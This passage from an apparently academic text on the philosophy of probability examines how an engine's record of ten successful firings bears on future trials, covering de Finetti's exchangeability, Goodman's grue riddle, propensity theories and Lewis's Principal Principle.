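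Data also can't settle a disagreement about hypotheses that differ only in what they predict for future trials. The discussion of Leibniz included two such hypotheses, a constant rate of 0.95 and a rate that falls from 0.95 to 0.2 after the tenth trial. A forecaster who initially gives the fall a probability of 20% will still give it 20% after ten successes. The forecaster's probability that the next ten trials all succeed is then 48%, compared with 60% if the rate were certain to stay at 0.95. All the priors in the table give such a fall a probability of zero, because they assume that one fixed rate governs both past and future trials.

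## Exchangeability: how past outcomes come to bear on future ones

The priors in the last section were probabilities for a success rate that nobody can observe. De Finetti thought that people should assign probabilities only to events they could observe, such as the engine firing on its eleventh trial. He showed how to forecast without starting from an unknown true rate. He started instead from the judgement that the trials are exchangeable, which means that the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that he regarded a rate as only a tool for getting from past observations to forecasts.

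Laplace's 11/21 for the running example doesn't need a rate either. It follows from Bayes's assumption that every number of successes is equally probable, which gives ten successes in ten trials a probability of 1/11 and twenty in twenty a probability of 1/21. Both outcomes are observable, and dividing the second probability by the first gives 11/21.

### Why independence rules out learning

A forecaster who treats the trials as independent, like someone who already knows a coin's bias, learns nothing from past outcomes about the next one. To learn from them, a forecaster needs probabilities that make the trials dependent on each other.

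This dependence can be entirely in the forecaster's information. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn of unknown composition and puts each one back. No draw physically affects the next, but a white ball is evidence that the urn contains many white balls, so it raises the probability of white on the next draw. Similarly, for the bag of three coins in the last section, the probability of heads is 73% on the first toss, 77% on the second if the first was heads, and 88% on the eleventh after ten heads.

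Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, describe exchangeability as de Finetti's version of Hume's uniformity principle. It replaces the vague idea that the future resembles the past with an exact symmetry in the forecaster's probabilities. This makes the principle much clearer, but it doesn't answer Hume's question of what could justify the principle.

### The representation theorem

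In the 1930s de Finetti proved that a forecaster who judges an endless series exchangeable has the same probabilities as a Bayesian with a prior over rates. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem for series of ones and zeros. If the series is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution over the rates from 0 to 1 for which the following holds: the probability of any particular string with s successes in n trials is the average of

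p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

over that distribution. The distribution does the work of a prior, and the expression is the probability of the string if the trials are IID with rate p. The converse is also true, since any average of IID series is exchangeable.

Schwarz (2025) sketches a short proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*. We treat the first ten trials as the start of a much longer series of N trials, and suppose for the moment that 90% of the N trials succeed. By exchangeability, every arrangement of the successes is equally probable, so the first ten outcomes are like ten balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, 90% of them white.

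| Balls in the urn, 90% of them white | Probability that ten draws are all white |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23.7% |
| 100 | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 34.7% |
| Any number, putting each ball back | 34.9% |

Ten draws hardly change the contents of a large urn, so drawing without replacement is almost the same as drawing with replacement, which is an IID process. The forecaster doesn't know that the proportion is 90%, so we have to average over the possible proportions. As N grows without limit, the proportion of successes becomes the limiting relative frequency, and this average becomes the one in the theorem.

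Here the limiting relative frequency is a quantity the forecaster is uncertain about. Fortini and Petrone stress that the prior and the posterior both express this uncertainty, which would disappear if anyone could see the whole series. For a forecaster who judges the trials exchangeable, the limit has consequences for the next ten trials, as it did not for the frequentist, because that judgement gives every string of outcomes a probability. If this forecaster learned that the limit was 0.9, the probability of ten successes would be 35%.

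But judging a coin's tosses exchangeable also requires the forecaster to be certain that the relative frequency of heads has a limit. Before the first toss, the forecaster has already given probability zero to a pattern like Hájek's, in which the runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length and the frequency never converges.

Fortini and Petrone also describe how de Finetti used the theorem to explain what frequentists do. In an endless exchangeable series, the observed fraction and the forecast for the next trial converge to the same limit with probability 1. Using the observed fraction as an approximate forecast is therefore "permissible" after many trials. But this probability of 1 is the forecaster's own. The forecaster from the last section, who excluded rates above 0.9, is certain that the fraction of successes will not stay above 0.9 forever. If the engine never fails, the fraction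 stays at 1, but this person's forecast for the next trial never rises above 0.9.

In an endless series, exchangeability alone ensures that past successes do not lower the probability of future ones, but it does not determine how much, if at all, they raise it. In the running example, ten more successes after ten must be at least as probable as ten successes were at the start, because the probability of twenty successes is the average of p^20, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. A forecaster who starts with a probability of one-half for each trial can therefore give ten more successes any probability from 1/1024 to 1.

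### Series that must end

Even that weak guarantee can fail if the series is finite. Suppose a box holds twenty fuses, exactly ten of which work, and someone who knows this tests them in random order. The tests are exchangeable, but after ten successes the other ten fuses are certain to fail.

The representation theorem can fail too. Gavalakis and colleagues give an example from Diaconis, which we can describe as drawing both balls, without replacement, from an urn with one white ball and one black ball. White then black has a probability of one-half, and so does black then white, so the draws are exchangeable. Suppose these probabilities were an average over IID series, with p as the rate for white. Two white balls are impossible, so the average of p² would be zero, and p would be certain to be 0. Two black balls are also impossible, so p would also be certain to be 1. These conclusions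 contradict each other, so the probabilities can't be such an average.

The problem shrinks as the series gets longer. In an average of IID series with two possible outcomes, the probability that the first two outcomes differ is never more than one-half. If balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that is half white and half black, the probability that the first two differ in colour is 1 with two balls in the urn, 2/3 with four and 0.505 with a hundred.

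In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman derived a general limit on the discrepancy. For an exchangeable series of n trials with two outcomes, some average of IID series matches the probability of every event in the first k trials to within 2k/n. The paper gives the limit as 4k/n because it defines distance as twice the largest difference in probability. The record and the forecast in the running example together cover twenty trials. If they begin an exchangeable series of 1,000, no probability differs by more than 0.04. For a series of forty, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than that.

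A difference of 0.04 can still change the forecast greatly, because the forecast is a ratio of two small probabilities. Suppose the average of IID series gives Laplace's values of 1/11 for ten successes and 1/21 for twenty. Diaconis and Freedman's limits then allow any forecast from 7% to 100% for a series of 1,000 trials, but only from 51.8% to 52.9% for a series of 100,000. These are worst cases, and the real discrepancy may be much smaller.

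Vovk compared exchangeability and IID by asking whether a statistical test could tell them apart. For an endless series, no test can, because any result that would justify rejecting one assumption at a given significance level would also justify rejecting the other. For a series of fixed length, some tests can. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, the probability of exactly 500 heads is at most 2.52% under IID, whatever the coin's bias. A statistician who had chosen this result in advance as the test could therefore reject IID at the 5% level. But if someone shuffles a pack of 500 red and 500 black cards, deals them all out and counts the red ones as heads, the series is exchangeable and is certain to contain exactly 500 heads.

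The gap can be much wider for trials with many possible outcomes. Suppose seven measurements are the numbers 1 to 7 in some order. This result has a probability of at most 0.6% under IID, but it can be certain under exchangeability. For trials with only two outcomes, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. In a series of twenty such trials, an event's highest possible probability under exchangeability is at most 5.7 times its highest under IID.

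Kolmogorov thought that infinite sequences did not belong in discussions of real applications, because nobody observes one. Vovk answers that de Finetti's theorem also applies to someone who observes outcomes one at a time without fixing their number in advance, as long as they judge all the potential trials exchangeable. An engine that engineers could go on firing indefinitely roughly fits this description. If the engine has a design life of twenty firings, the results for finite sequences are more appropriate.

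### Stating the forecasting rule directly

Forecasters can also do without a prior by stating a rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible record. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic View on Predictive Constructions for Bayesian Learning*, call this the predictive approach. For successes and failures, the rule gives a probability of success on the first trial, on the second trial after a success, on the second trial after a failure, and so on. The probability of any string of outcomes is the product of the probabilities of each outcome given those before it. Under Laplace's rule, for example, success, success, failure has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. By a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea, any such rule determines exactly one probability distribution over endless series of outcomes.

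Many rules give series that are not exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone set out two conditions that a rule must meet, and that are enough when both hold. For trials with two outcomes, they are:

- The forecast depends only on the numbers of successes and failures in the record, not on their order.
- After any record, the next two trials are as likely to be a success followed by a failure as a failure followed by a success.

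A rule that gives recent trials more weight breaks the order condition. *Some Cautionary Tales About Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a family of such rules. In one version, the probability of success starts at one-half and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each success, or towards 0 after each failure. It is 79% after a failure followed by nine successes, but 73% after nine successes followed by a failure. After ten successes, this rule gives an 83% probability of success on the next trial and a 30% probability of success on all of the next ten. An engineer who suspects that the engine is changing might prefer it to Laplace's rule.

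A forecaster can also meet the order condition and break the one about the next two trials. For example, a forecaster might give success a probability of 0.9 when successes outnumber failures, 0.1 when failures outnumber successes, and 0.5 when they are equal. This rule uses only the two totals. But after one success, the probability of a success and then a failure is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while that of a failure and then a success is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A forecaster who uses this rule therefore treats order as relevant, perhaps without noticing.

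One attraction of the predictive approach is that people make judgments about things they could observe. An engineer may have no opinion about the shape of a prior but a clear one about what to expect after a single success. However, Berti and colleagues warn that choosing a prediction rule may be as difficult as choosing a prior, and that the conditions for exchangeability are hard to check in real problems. For exchangeable series the two choices are equivalent, because each rule corresponds to exactly one prior. For example, Fortini and Petrone cite a proof by Diaconis and Ylvisaker that if the forecast is always a linear function of the observed fraction, the prior must be a beta distribution. Johnson's postulate does not imply linearity for trials with only two outcomes, so a forecaster who assumes linearity there has in effect assumed a beta prior.

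### What the straight rule implies

The straight rule appeared in the last section as the case λ = 0 of Carnap's family. Dreassi and colleagues show, without using a prior, that anyone who follows it from the first trial on is certain that every outcome will repeat the first. After one success the observed fraction is 1, so the rule gives the second trial probability 1 of success. A second success keeps the fraction at 1 for the third trial, and so on. The same reasoning applies if the first trial fails.

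These probabilities, like those for the hidden switch, obey the axioms, and the series is exchangeable. But they differ greatly from what most users of the straight rule believe. Suppose a forecaster who uses the rule sees seven successes and three failures and announces a probability of 0.7 for the next trial. The forecaster's own probabilities gave that record a probability of zero. Calculating a probability conditional on it would mean dividing by zero, so the axioms cannot give one.

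Statisticians nevertheless use observed fractions all the time. Dreassi and colleagues explain why this is reasonable by distinguishing between a predictive distribution and an estimate. A predictive distribution gives a forecaster's probabilities for the next outcome, and the predictive distributions for all possible records together fix the probability of every series. An estimate is a guess at something unknown, such as the limiting relative frequency. A statistician who uses an estimate assumes that the series is exchangeable but does not claim to know the probabilities behind it. The observed fraction is a sensible estimate because it converges to the limit. Dreassi and colleagues accept both approaches but object to mixing them by calling estimates predictive distributions.

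In the running example, the observed fraction is 1. This is a reasonable estimate of the limit, but it does not give a probability for the next ten trials, because that probability depends on how far the true limit might be from 1. Using 1 as the predictive probability would mean assigning failure a probability of 0.

A very small correction removes the certainty. Suppose the forecaster adds one-hundredth of an imaginary trial to the record, half of it a success and half a failure. After 1,000 real trials, the forecast differs from the observed fraction by at most 0.000005. But this forecaster gives some probability to all 1,024 possible results of the first ten trials, while the straight rule gives probability to only two of them. Two rules can therefore give closer and closer probabilities for the next trial and still differ greatly in which series they treat as possible. The corrected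 forecast is still not cautious, since after ten successes it gives ten more a probability of 99.6%.

### Goodman's riddle

A forecaster has to decide how to label the outcomes of trials before judging the trials exchangeable. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that predictions can depend on the labels. He called an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. If all the emeralds observed so far are green, they are also all grue. We predict that the next emerald will be green if we extend the pattern of green emeralds, but blue if we extend the pattern of grue ones.

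We can do the same with the engine by swapping the labels after trial ten. Let a "hit" be a success on one of the first ten trials or a failure on any later one, and let a "miss" be the opposite. The record of ten successes is then also a record of ten hits. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/21 to ten more successes. It gives the same probability to ten more hits, which would be ten failures. Nobody can consistently accept both forecasts, because the two outcomes can't both happen and their probabilities add up to more than 1. A forecaster who applies the rule to hits gives ten more successes a probability of 1 in 352,716, since they would be ten misses.

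Schwarz points out in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction* that probabilities that are exchangeable for labels like these are not exchangeable for the ordinary ones. Swapping the labels changes nothing in special cases, such as when the forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, but that forecaster doesn't learn from past tosses anyway.

An obvious objection is that the definition of a hit mentions trial ten and the definition of a success doesn't. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. People who had grown up with "hit" and "miss" would have to define a success as a hit on one of the first ten trials or a miss on a later one, so their definition of a success would mention trial ten.

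### Random sampling as a reply

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth looks for a difference between green and grue that doesn't depend on language. Suppose we sample emeralds at random, so that every order of observing them is equally probable, and suppose an emerald's colour is independent of when we observe it. Then our probabilities are exchangeable for green and blue.

Exchangeability then makes the grue hypothesis very improbable a priori. In a sample of twenty emeralds, there are 184,756 equally probable ways to arrange ten green ones and ten blue ones. The hypothesis that the first ten are green and the other ten blue describes only one of these arrangements, so its prior probability is at most 1 in 184,756. The hypothesis that all twenty are green has no such limit, because twenty green emeralds have only one possible arrangement.

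A defender of grue could run the same argument but assume exchangeability for grue and its opposite, "bleen". All-green would then be the hypothesis with the very low upper limit. Neth replies that random sampling does not lead to exchangeability for grue. Suppose we are about to observe two emeralds, and an emerald is grue if it is green and observed first or blue and observed second. Exchangeability for grue requires that two green emeralds be exactly as probable as two blue ones. But someone who samples at random may well give probability 0.6 to both being blue and 0.4 to both being green. For this person, learning that a particular emerald is grue raises the probability that it comes second from 0.5 to 0.6, while learning that it is green leaves that probability at 0.5.

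Neth accepts that the axioms of probability do not require anyone to choose exchangeability for green. A defender of grue can insist that colour depends on the order of observation, but this is a strange belief about emeralds and sampling, and using the word "grue" does not commit anyone to it.

The argument is convincing for emeralds, but it applies to only one version of the running example. Both of Neth's premises hold for the inspector who picks ten of a factory's twenty engines by lot, but they do not both hold for twenty firings of one engine, because the first ten firings are not a random sample. In that case, exchangeability for successes needs other support, such as knowledge of how the engine works.

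### Partial exchangeability

Another reply is to weaken the assumption. Trials are partially exchangeable if they fall into kinds and the order of outcomes within each kind makes no difference to their probability. For example, an engineer might judge the warm-weather firings exchangeable with each other, and the cold-weather firings likewise, without treating the two kinds alike. If firings of both kinds could continue forever, a version of de Finetti's theorem gives the engineer a joint prior over two rates, one for each kind.

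Suppose all ten successes came in warm weather, the next ten firings will be in cold weather, and the success rate in each kind of weather has a uniform prior. How much the warm-weather record affects the cold-weather forecast then depends on how the joint prior connects the two rates.

| Connection between the two rates | Ten successes in the next ten | Ten failures in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
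| They are equal | 52.4% | 0.0003% |
| They are independent | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| They add up to 1 | 0.0003% | 52.4% |

If the rates are independent, the record makes no difference, and the probability of ten successes is still the 1/11 that Laplace's assumption gives before any trials. An engineer who thinks the rates are as likely to be equal as independent will put the probability of ten successes at 31%.

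The same table describes Goodman's riddle if the two kinds are "up to trial ten" and "after trial ten". A forecaster who applies Laplace's rule to successes assumes that the two success rates are equal, while one who applies it to hits assumes that they add up to 1. Both judge the trials partially exchangeable, so partial exchangeability does not settle their dispute. But it shows that they disagree about how the engine's later behaviour relates to its earlier behaviour, not just about words.

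A trial's kind can also depend on the previous outcome. Suppose the engine's chance of firing depends on whether it fired last time, so a forecaster treats trials that follow a success as one kind and trials that follow a failure as another. Ten straight successes include nine that follow a success. With a uniform prior for the success rate after a success, independent of everything else, the probability of ten more successes is 10/20, or 50%, close to Laplace's 52%. But none of the ten trials follows a failure, so the forecaster learns nothing from them about what would happen after a failure.

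*Learning and projectibility* describes how scarce such symmetries are in nature. An animal raised in a cage or maze, where objects stay in fixed positions, can have considerable difficulty adapting to the wild. Even long and perfectly regular experience in the cage is experience of a different kind of case.

### Coherence and truth

Schwarz discusses a more general reply to Goodman by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Anyone whose probabilities are exchangeable for some set of labels will expect past frequencies of those labels to continue. This holds for both the forecaster who uses hits and the one who uses successes. On this view, people with suitable symmetries in their beliefs will learn from experience, but they may learn different things from the same record.

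Schwarz does not think this solves the problem of induction. Someone could start out nearly certain that they will see 100 black ravens followed by a white one. After seeing 100 black ravens, they would confidently expect a white one without breaking any rule of probability. Schwarz thinks a solution must explain why this person is irrational, and that calling them irrational only from other people's point of view "amounts to capitulation".

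De Finetti would not have claimed to show that the person is wrong about the ravens. His theory ensures that a person's probabilities are coherent, but not that they are true. Coherent probabilities fit together and do not commit the person to bets that guarantee a loss. In its strict form, the theory has no objective chances for the forecasts to match, and "unknown chance" is shorthand for a pattern in someone's beliefs about outcomes. Diaconis and Skyrms wrote that "nothing is lost" by giving up objective chance in this way, because the mathematics of learning stays the same.

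Schwarz thinks this is an exaggeration, since scientists also make claims about chance, such as that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds. Two scientists with very different symmetries in their beliefs could see the same data, and one could put the half-life at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. It is hard to accept that neither is objectively wrong. Bayesians usually answer that different priors converge as data accumulate. Schwarz suggests going further and treating some priors as irrational. That would restore objectivity, but it would require a standard for choosing among priors, which de Finetti's theorem does not provide.

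The forecasters' probabilities also converge too late to help with predicting the engine's next few trials. Suppose it succeeds on another 1,000 trials after the first ten. The forecaster who applied Laplace's rule to hits has now seen ten hits and 1,000 misses, and gives the next success a probability of 1,001/1,012, or 98.9%. By then the two forecasters nearly agree, but before trial eleven one gave ten more successes a probability of 52% and the other less than one in 350,000. Both were coherent, so an engineer who wanted to reject the lower figure would have to point to something about the engine, such as the absence of any part that changes its behaviour after the tenth firing.

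## Propensities as the link between past and future trials

According to propensity theories, the probability of an outcome is a set-up's physical tendency to produce it, and this tendency connects past trials with future ones. An engineer who defends a forecast by pointing to the engine's parts likewise treats the probability of success as a fact about the engine. If the engine fired ten times because it has a strong tendency to fire, and it keeps that tendency, it will probably fire the next ten times too.

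### Peirce's would-be

In 1878 Peirce defined the probability of an event as the number of times it happens divided by the number of occasions on which it could have happened. About thirty years later, in *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances* (reprinted in 1978), he called this definition "manifestly wrong, for probability relates to the future". Nobody can say how many times people will throw a given die. The owner could settle the number by dissolving the die in nitric acid after one throw, but Peirce thought this only made the definition look more preposterous, since the probability of a six doesn't depend on when the throwing stops.

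Peirce's new proposal was that the die has a "would-be", a property similar to a person's habit. Someone can have a habit of locking the door even when they aren't locking it, and a die can have its would-be while it sits in a drawer. Peirce added that even an endless series of acts is not itself a habit or a would-be. On this view, von Mises's endless sequences at best display a property that the die already has.

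Peirce also stated a condition for using past frequencies. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), he said that a ratio will hold good in the long run if nothing changes in a way that materially affects the result. *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) gives the example of someone who throws an irregular die about ten thousand times and records how often each face turns up. This person can safely expect similar frequencies in another long series "until the die gets worn down", at least if they throw it from the same box in the same way.

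### Popper's loaded die

The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed a propensity theory in 1957, with little knowledge of Peirce's writings. He had been a frequentist and changed his mind partly because of quantum mechanics. Physicists assign a probability to the decay of a single atom, which a frequentist can understand only as a statement about a large collection of atoms.

Popper gave another reason in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959). Suppose a loaded die has a probability of 1/4 of landing on six, and someone throws it many times but swaps in a fair die for two or three of the throws. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still about 1/4, but the probability of a six on the throws with the fair die is 1/6. A frequentist can reply that those throws belong to a different series, made up of throws with a fair die. Popper thought that a frequentist who replies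 this way has given up the frequency interpretation. If the conditions that produce a throw determine which series it belongs to, the probability depends on those conditions, and they can exist even if someone throws the die only once.

Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* (2004), uses a similar example. Someone tosses a coin N times and then throws a die forever, counting a one as "heads" and every other number as "tails". Nobody who saw heads on half of the coin tosses would expect heads on half of the die throws. With a single coin we do expect the frequency to continue, because we assume that the probability of heads stays the same from toss to toss. But a probability can't be the same on every toss unless each toss has one, and frequentists say that single tosses don't. Appleby doesn't believe in propensities, and takes probability to be about what someone can reasonably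 expect. But propensity theorists can use the argument too, because it shows that anyone who extends a frequency to new trials relies on probabilities for single trials.

### Long-run and single-case propensities

*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* points out that Popper says in some passages that a propensity shows itself in long-run frequencies, and in others that it shows itself in the outcome of a single experiment. Later philosophers disagreed about which account to develop.

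Ian Hacking and Donald Gillies developed long-run theories, in which a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies in a long series of repetitions. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, considers Gillies's theory the most accomplished of those meant to make probability statements directly testable. On this theory, an engine with a propensity of 0.9 tends to fire in about 90% of a long series of trials. This implies nothing about the eleventh trial alone, and Gillies uses credences for single events. It also implies nothing about the next ten trials, which are only one block in a long series, as they were for von Mises, so Salmon's problem of the short run remains.

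James Fetzer and David Miller defended single-case theories, in which each trial has its own propensity. In *Statistical probabilities* (1974), Fetzer compared such theories with frequentism as interpretations of statistical laws. In *Single-case probabilities* (1991), Miller argued that propensities gave the only available objective account that made proper sense of both single trials and long series. On a single-case theory, an engine can have a propensity of 0.9 to fire on the eleventh trial, even if it never fires again. The next ten trials together also have a definite propensity to succeed.

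The single-case theory therefore gives the kind of answer we want, but its propensities are harder to measure. If a trial's propensity depends on everything that could affect the result, which for Miller means the whole state of the world at the time, no trial happens twice under the same conditions, so a record of other trials has no obvious bearing on this one. If the propensity depends only on a short list of conditions, such as the engine, the fuel and the temperature, we can repeat the trial, but its propensity may change when we change the list, which is the reference class problem again.

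Determinism makes the choice of conditions even more important. If the complete state of the engine and its surroundings determines whether it will fire, its single-case propensity to fire on the eleventh trial is either 0 or 1. A probability of 0.9 could then be a credence, or a long-run propensity of conditions that leave out some details, but it couldn't be the engine's single-case propensity on that trial.

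*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* also raises the objection that explanations of propensity are circular. We can define a fragile glass as one that breaks when dropped. But an engine with a propensity of 0.9 to fire doesn't always fire nine times in ten trials. Its propensity only makes a frequency near 0.9 *probable* in a long series, so the explanation relies on the concept of probability, which it was supposed to explain. The same problem arises for a single trial, since the engine will only probably fire. Ronald Giere and others reply that we can't define electric charge in simpler terms either, and that we understand it through its role in physical theory. This reply is reasonable if propensities are part of a successful theory, but it means giving up the hope of explaining probability in terms of something more basic.

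### From a propensity to a forecast

If each trial has the same propensity p of success and the trials are independent, the probability of ten successes in ten trials is p^10, which is 0.599 for p = 0.95 and 0.349 for p = 0.9. A known long-run rate in IID trials gives the same figures, but the propensity theorist can say that they describe the next ten firings themselves, rather than an endless series that contains them.

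The formula assumes a constant propensity as well as independent trials. Suppose wear lowers the propensity by 0.01 with each firing, from 0.95 on the eleventh trial to 0.86 on the twentieth. The probability of ten successes is then 0.95 × 0.94 × … × 0.86, or 36.7%, instead of 59.9%. This forecast makes sense even though each propensity lasts for only one trial. *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)* (D'Agostini, 2016) notes that a propensity may change with time, as other physical quantities do. If it does, no one can observe a long-run frequency for its value at a given moment, because each trial takes place at a different moment.

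Ten successes do not establish the value of p, since rates from 0.8 upwards could easily have produced them. They also don't establish that p was the same in all ten trials, let alone that it will be the same in the next ten. Appleby imagines that Alice spins a roulette wheel once, gets the number 11 and concludes that the wheel is fair, which is obviously a bad argument. Bob tosses a coin 100 times, gets 50 heads in no apparent order and concludes that the coin is fair. His argument seems much better, but 100 tosses are mathematically equivalent to one spin of a wheel with 2^100 sectors, so if he assumes nothing else, his argument is no better than Alice's.

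The first ten firings are like one spin of a wheel with 1,024 sectors, one for each possible series of successes and failures. Someone who has seen one spin and knows nothing else about the wheel can't say where it will stop next. The record is informative only if the forecaster restricts the possibilities, for example by assuming that the firings are independent and all have the same probability of success, p. Ten successes are then evidence for high values of p over low ones.

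To justify this restriction, an experimenter has to know that the trials are alike in the ways that affect the result. Appleby considers an experimenter who tosses a coin by several visibly different methods and doesn't record which method was used for each toss. Most people would dismiss the results, because the probability of heads could have varied from toss to toss. A serious experimenter therefore standardises the tossing method, but this requires knowing which differences between tosses affect the result.

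The problem of induction therefore also applies to the set-up. Hume asked why we should expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, and we now have to ask why the engine should keep the tendency it had. This question is at least more specific, and an engineer can investigate it by measuring the wear on a seal or checking the fuel. But an engineer who expects a sound seal to last ten more firings is still relying on how such seals have behaved before.

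### Probabilities for propensities

When we don't know a propensity, we can have credences about its possible values. D'Agostini demonstrates this to audiences with six boxes, each containing five balls that are either black or white. The first box has no white balls, the second has one, and so on up to the sixth, which has five. He picks a box at random, draws a ball, shows its colour and puts it back. The audience then has to judge, without anyone looking inside, which box it is and what colour will come next.

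At the start everyone gives each box a probability of 1/6. If the first ball is white, it can't have come from the box with no white balls, and the probability that the next ball is white is 73.3%. A box with five white balls is more likely to produce a white ball than a box with one, so the draw is stronger evidence for the boxes with more white balls. After four white balls in a row, the probability of another is 90.4%. Most people, however, say after the first white ball that the other five boxes are still equally probable, and some work out a probability of 15/25, or 60%, for the next ball, because 15 of the 25 balls in those boxes are white.

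We can continue the calculation to ten white balls and forecast the next ten draws.

| White balls in the box | Credence at the start | After one white | After ten whites | Propensity to give ten more whites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 6.7% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
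| 5 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 89.8% | 100% |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the results gives a probability of 90.8% for ten more white balls. This is much higher than Laplace's 52%, mainly because one of the six boxes can give only white balls and had a probability of 1/6 from the start.

The method is the same as updating a prior over success rates, but here the rates belong to real boxes. D'Agostini uses the example to separate two things that people call probability, credence and propensity. As the white balls appear, the audience's credences change, but the box's propensity to give white stays the same because it depends only on the box's contents. D'Agostini compares this propensity to the 64% probability that a positive kaon, a subatomic particle, will decay into a muon and a neutrino. Physicists treat that probability as a property of the particle.

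D'Agostini also shows the audience another box that visibly holds five white and five black balls. Before any draws, the probability of white is 50% for both this box and the mystery box. In many audiences, a good number of people still prefer to bet on the known box, even when the winning colour changes from white to black. This pattern is known as the Ellsberg paradox. These preferences are inconsistent, because someone who thinks white is more likely from the known box should think black is more likely from the mystery box.

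The forecasts for the two boxes do differ over longer runs. The probability of ten white balls in a row is 1/1024, or 0.1%, for the known box and 18.6% for the mystery box, because the mystery box might hold only white balls. A credence of one-half for the next trial can come from knowing the propensity or from averaging over many possible propensities, and the forecast for ten trials depends on which of these it came from.

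At the end of the session, D'Agostini puts the mystery box back among the others and shuffles them without revealing the answer, which usually disappoints the audience. Scientists likewise can't open an electron and read its mass on a label, and the engineer with ten successful firings can't look up the engine's propensity.

### Why a propensity should guide belief

In the box example, we assumed that someone who knows that a box has a propensity of 0.8 to give white should have a credence of 0.8 in white. D'Agostini thought this obvious. The philosopher David Lewis named it the Principal Principle. "Chance" is the usual word in this debate for an objective probability of a single event, and Lewis used it interchangeably with "propensity" in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980).

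Lewis introduced the principle with questions about a coin toss. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50% and know nothing else relevant, your credence in heads should be 50%. If you then learn that the coin is unevenly weighted and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, you should probably doubt that the chance is 50%. But if you remain certain that it is, your credence in heads should stay at 50%.

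If you are uncertain about the chance of an outcome, your credence in that outcome should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. For example, if you have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, your credence in heads should be 62%.

Let A be a proposition, such as "the next ten trials will all succeed", and let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x. Let E be any other evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. In its general form, the Principal Principle requires any reasonable initial credence in A, given X and E, to equal x.

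Admissible evidence is evidence that affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about its chance. Lewis did not fully define it, but he counted as admissible information about history up to the time in question and information about how chances depend on history. The record of the first ten trials is therefore admissible before the eleventh. Someone certain that the trials are independent with a propensity of 0.9 keeps a forecast of 35% for the next ten, whatever happened in the first ten. For everyone else, the record affects the forecast by changing their credences about the propensity.

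Evidence from the future is usually inadmissible. If a reliable witness reports after a toss that the coin landed heads, your credence in heads should be close to 100%, even if you are still sure that the chance just before the toss was 50%. Information about future chances can also reveal outcomes. If each trial has a propensity of 0.9 to succeed, the chance that trials eleven to twenty all succeed is 35% before trial eleven and 59% once the first five of them have succeeded. If someone with reliable foreknowledge tells you before trial eleven that this chance will be 59% after trial fifteen, you can infer that the next five trials will succeed, and your credence in all ten successes should rise to 59% immediately.

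Most people find the Principal Principle hard to deny, but propensity theorists also need to explain why it's true. A propensity is supposed to be a physical feature of the engine, like its mass, and an engine's mass of 0.9 tonnes gives us no reason to have a credence of 0.9 in anything. Lewis made this objection in *Humean Supervenience Debugged* (1994). He could dimly see why frequencies and symmetries should constrain credence, but not why some further, unanalysed quantity should, and he argued that calling the quantity "chance" did not explain it.

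Some propensity theorists reply that a chance is by definition something that should guide belief, just as a bachelor is by definition unmarried. But we then need evidence that the engine has a property that meets this definition, and the definition cannot provide that.

Others appeal to success in betting. Suppose the engine's propensity to fire is 0.9, and before each of 100 independent trials someone pays 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the engine fires. The chance that this person loses money overall is less than one in a billion. But this is a reason to buy the tickets only for someone who already lets chances guide belief. Someone who doesn't see a propensity of 0.9 as a reason to expect success in a single trial has no reason to expect an overall profit just because its chance is very high. The argument has the same circularity that Lindley found in frequentist uses of the law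 of large numbers.

Ned Hall gave a better reply in 2004, arguing that Lewis's own kind of theory explains the Principal Principle no better. This seems right at least about bare frequencies, because a frequency doesn't determine a credence for the next ten trials without a further assumption. But Hall's argument shows only that the rival theories share the difficulty. The principle may also conflict with other assumptions about credence. In *The Principal Principle and Subjective Bayesianism*, Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that subjective Bayesians who adopt it must sometimes reject judgements normally considered reasonable.

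### Chances as a summary of the whole pattern

Lewis's alternative was the best-system account. It starts from a complete list of everything that ever happens, past and future, with no propensities in it. Many theories could describe this list, some simple but leaving out a lot, others informative but complicated. A theory that includes chances fits the list better if it assigns a higher probability to what actually happens. The best system is the theory that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit, and the chances are the probabilities it assigns.

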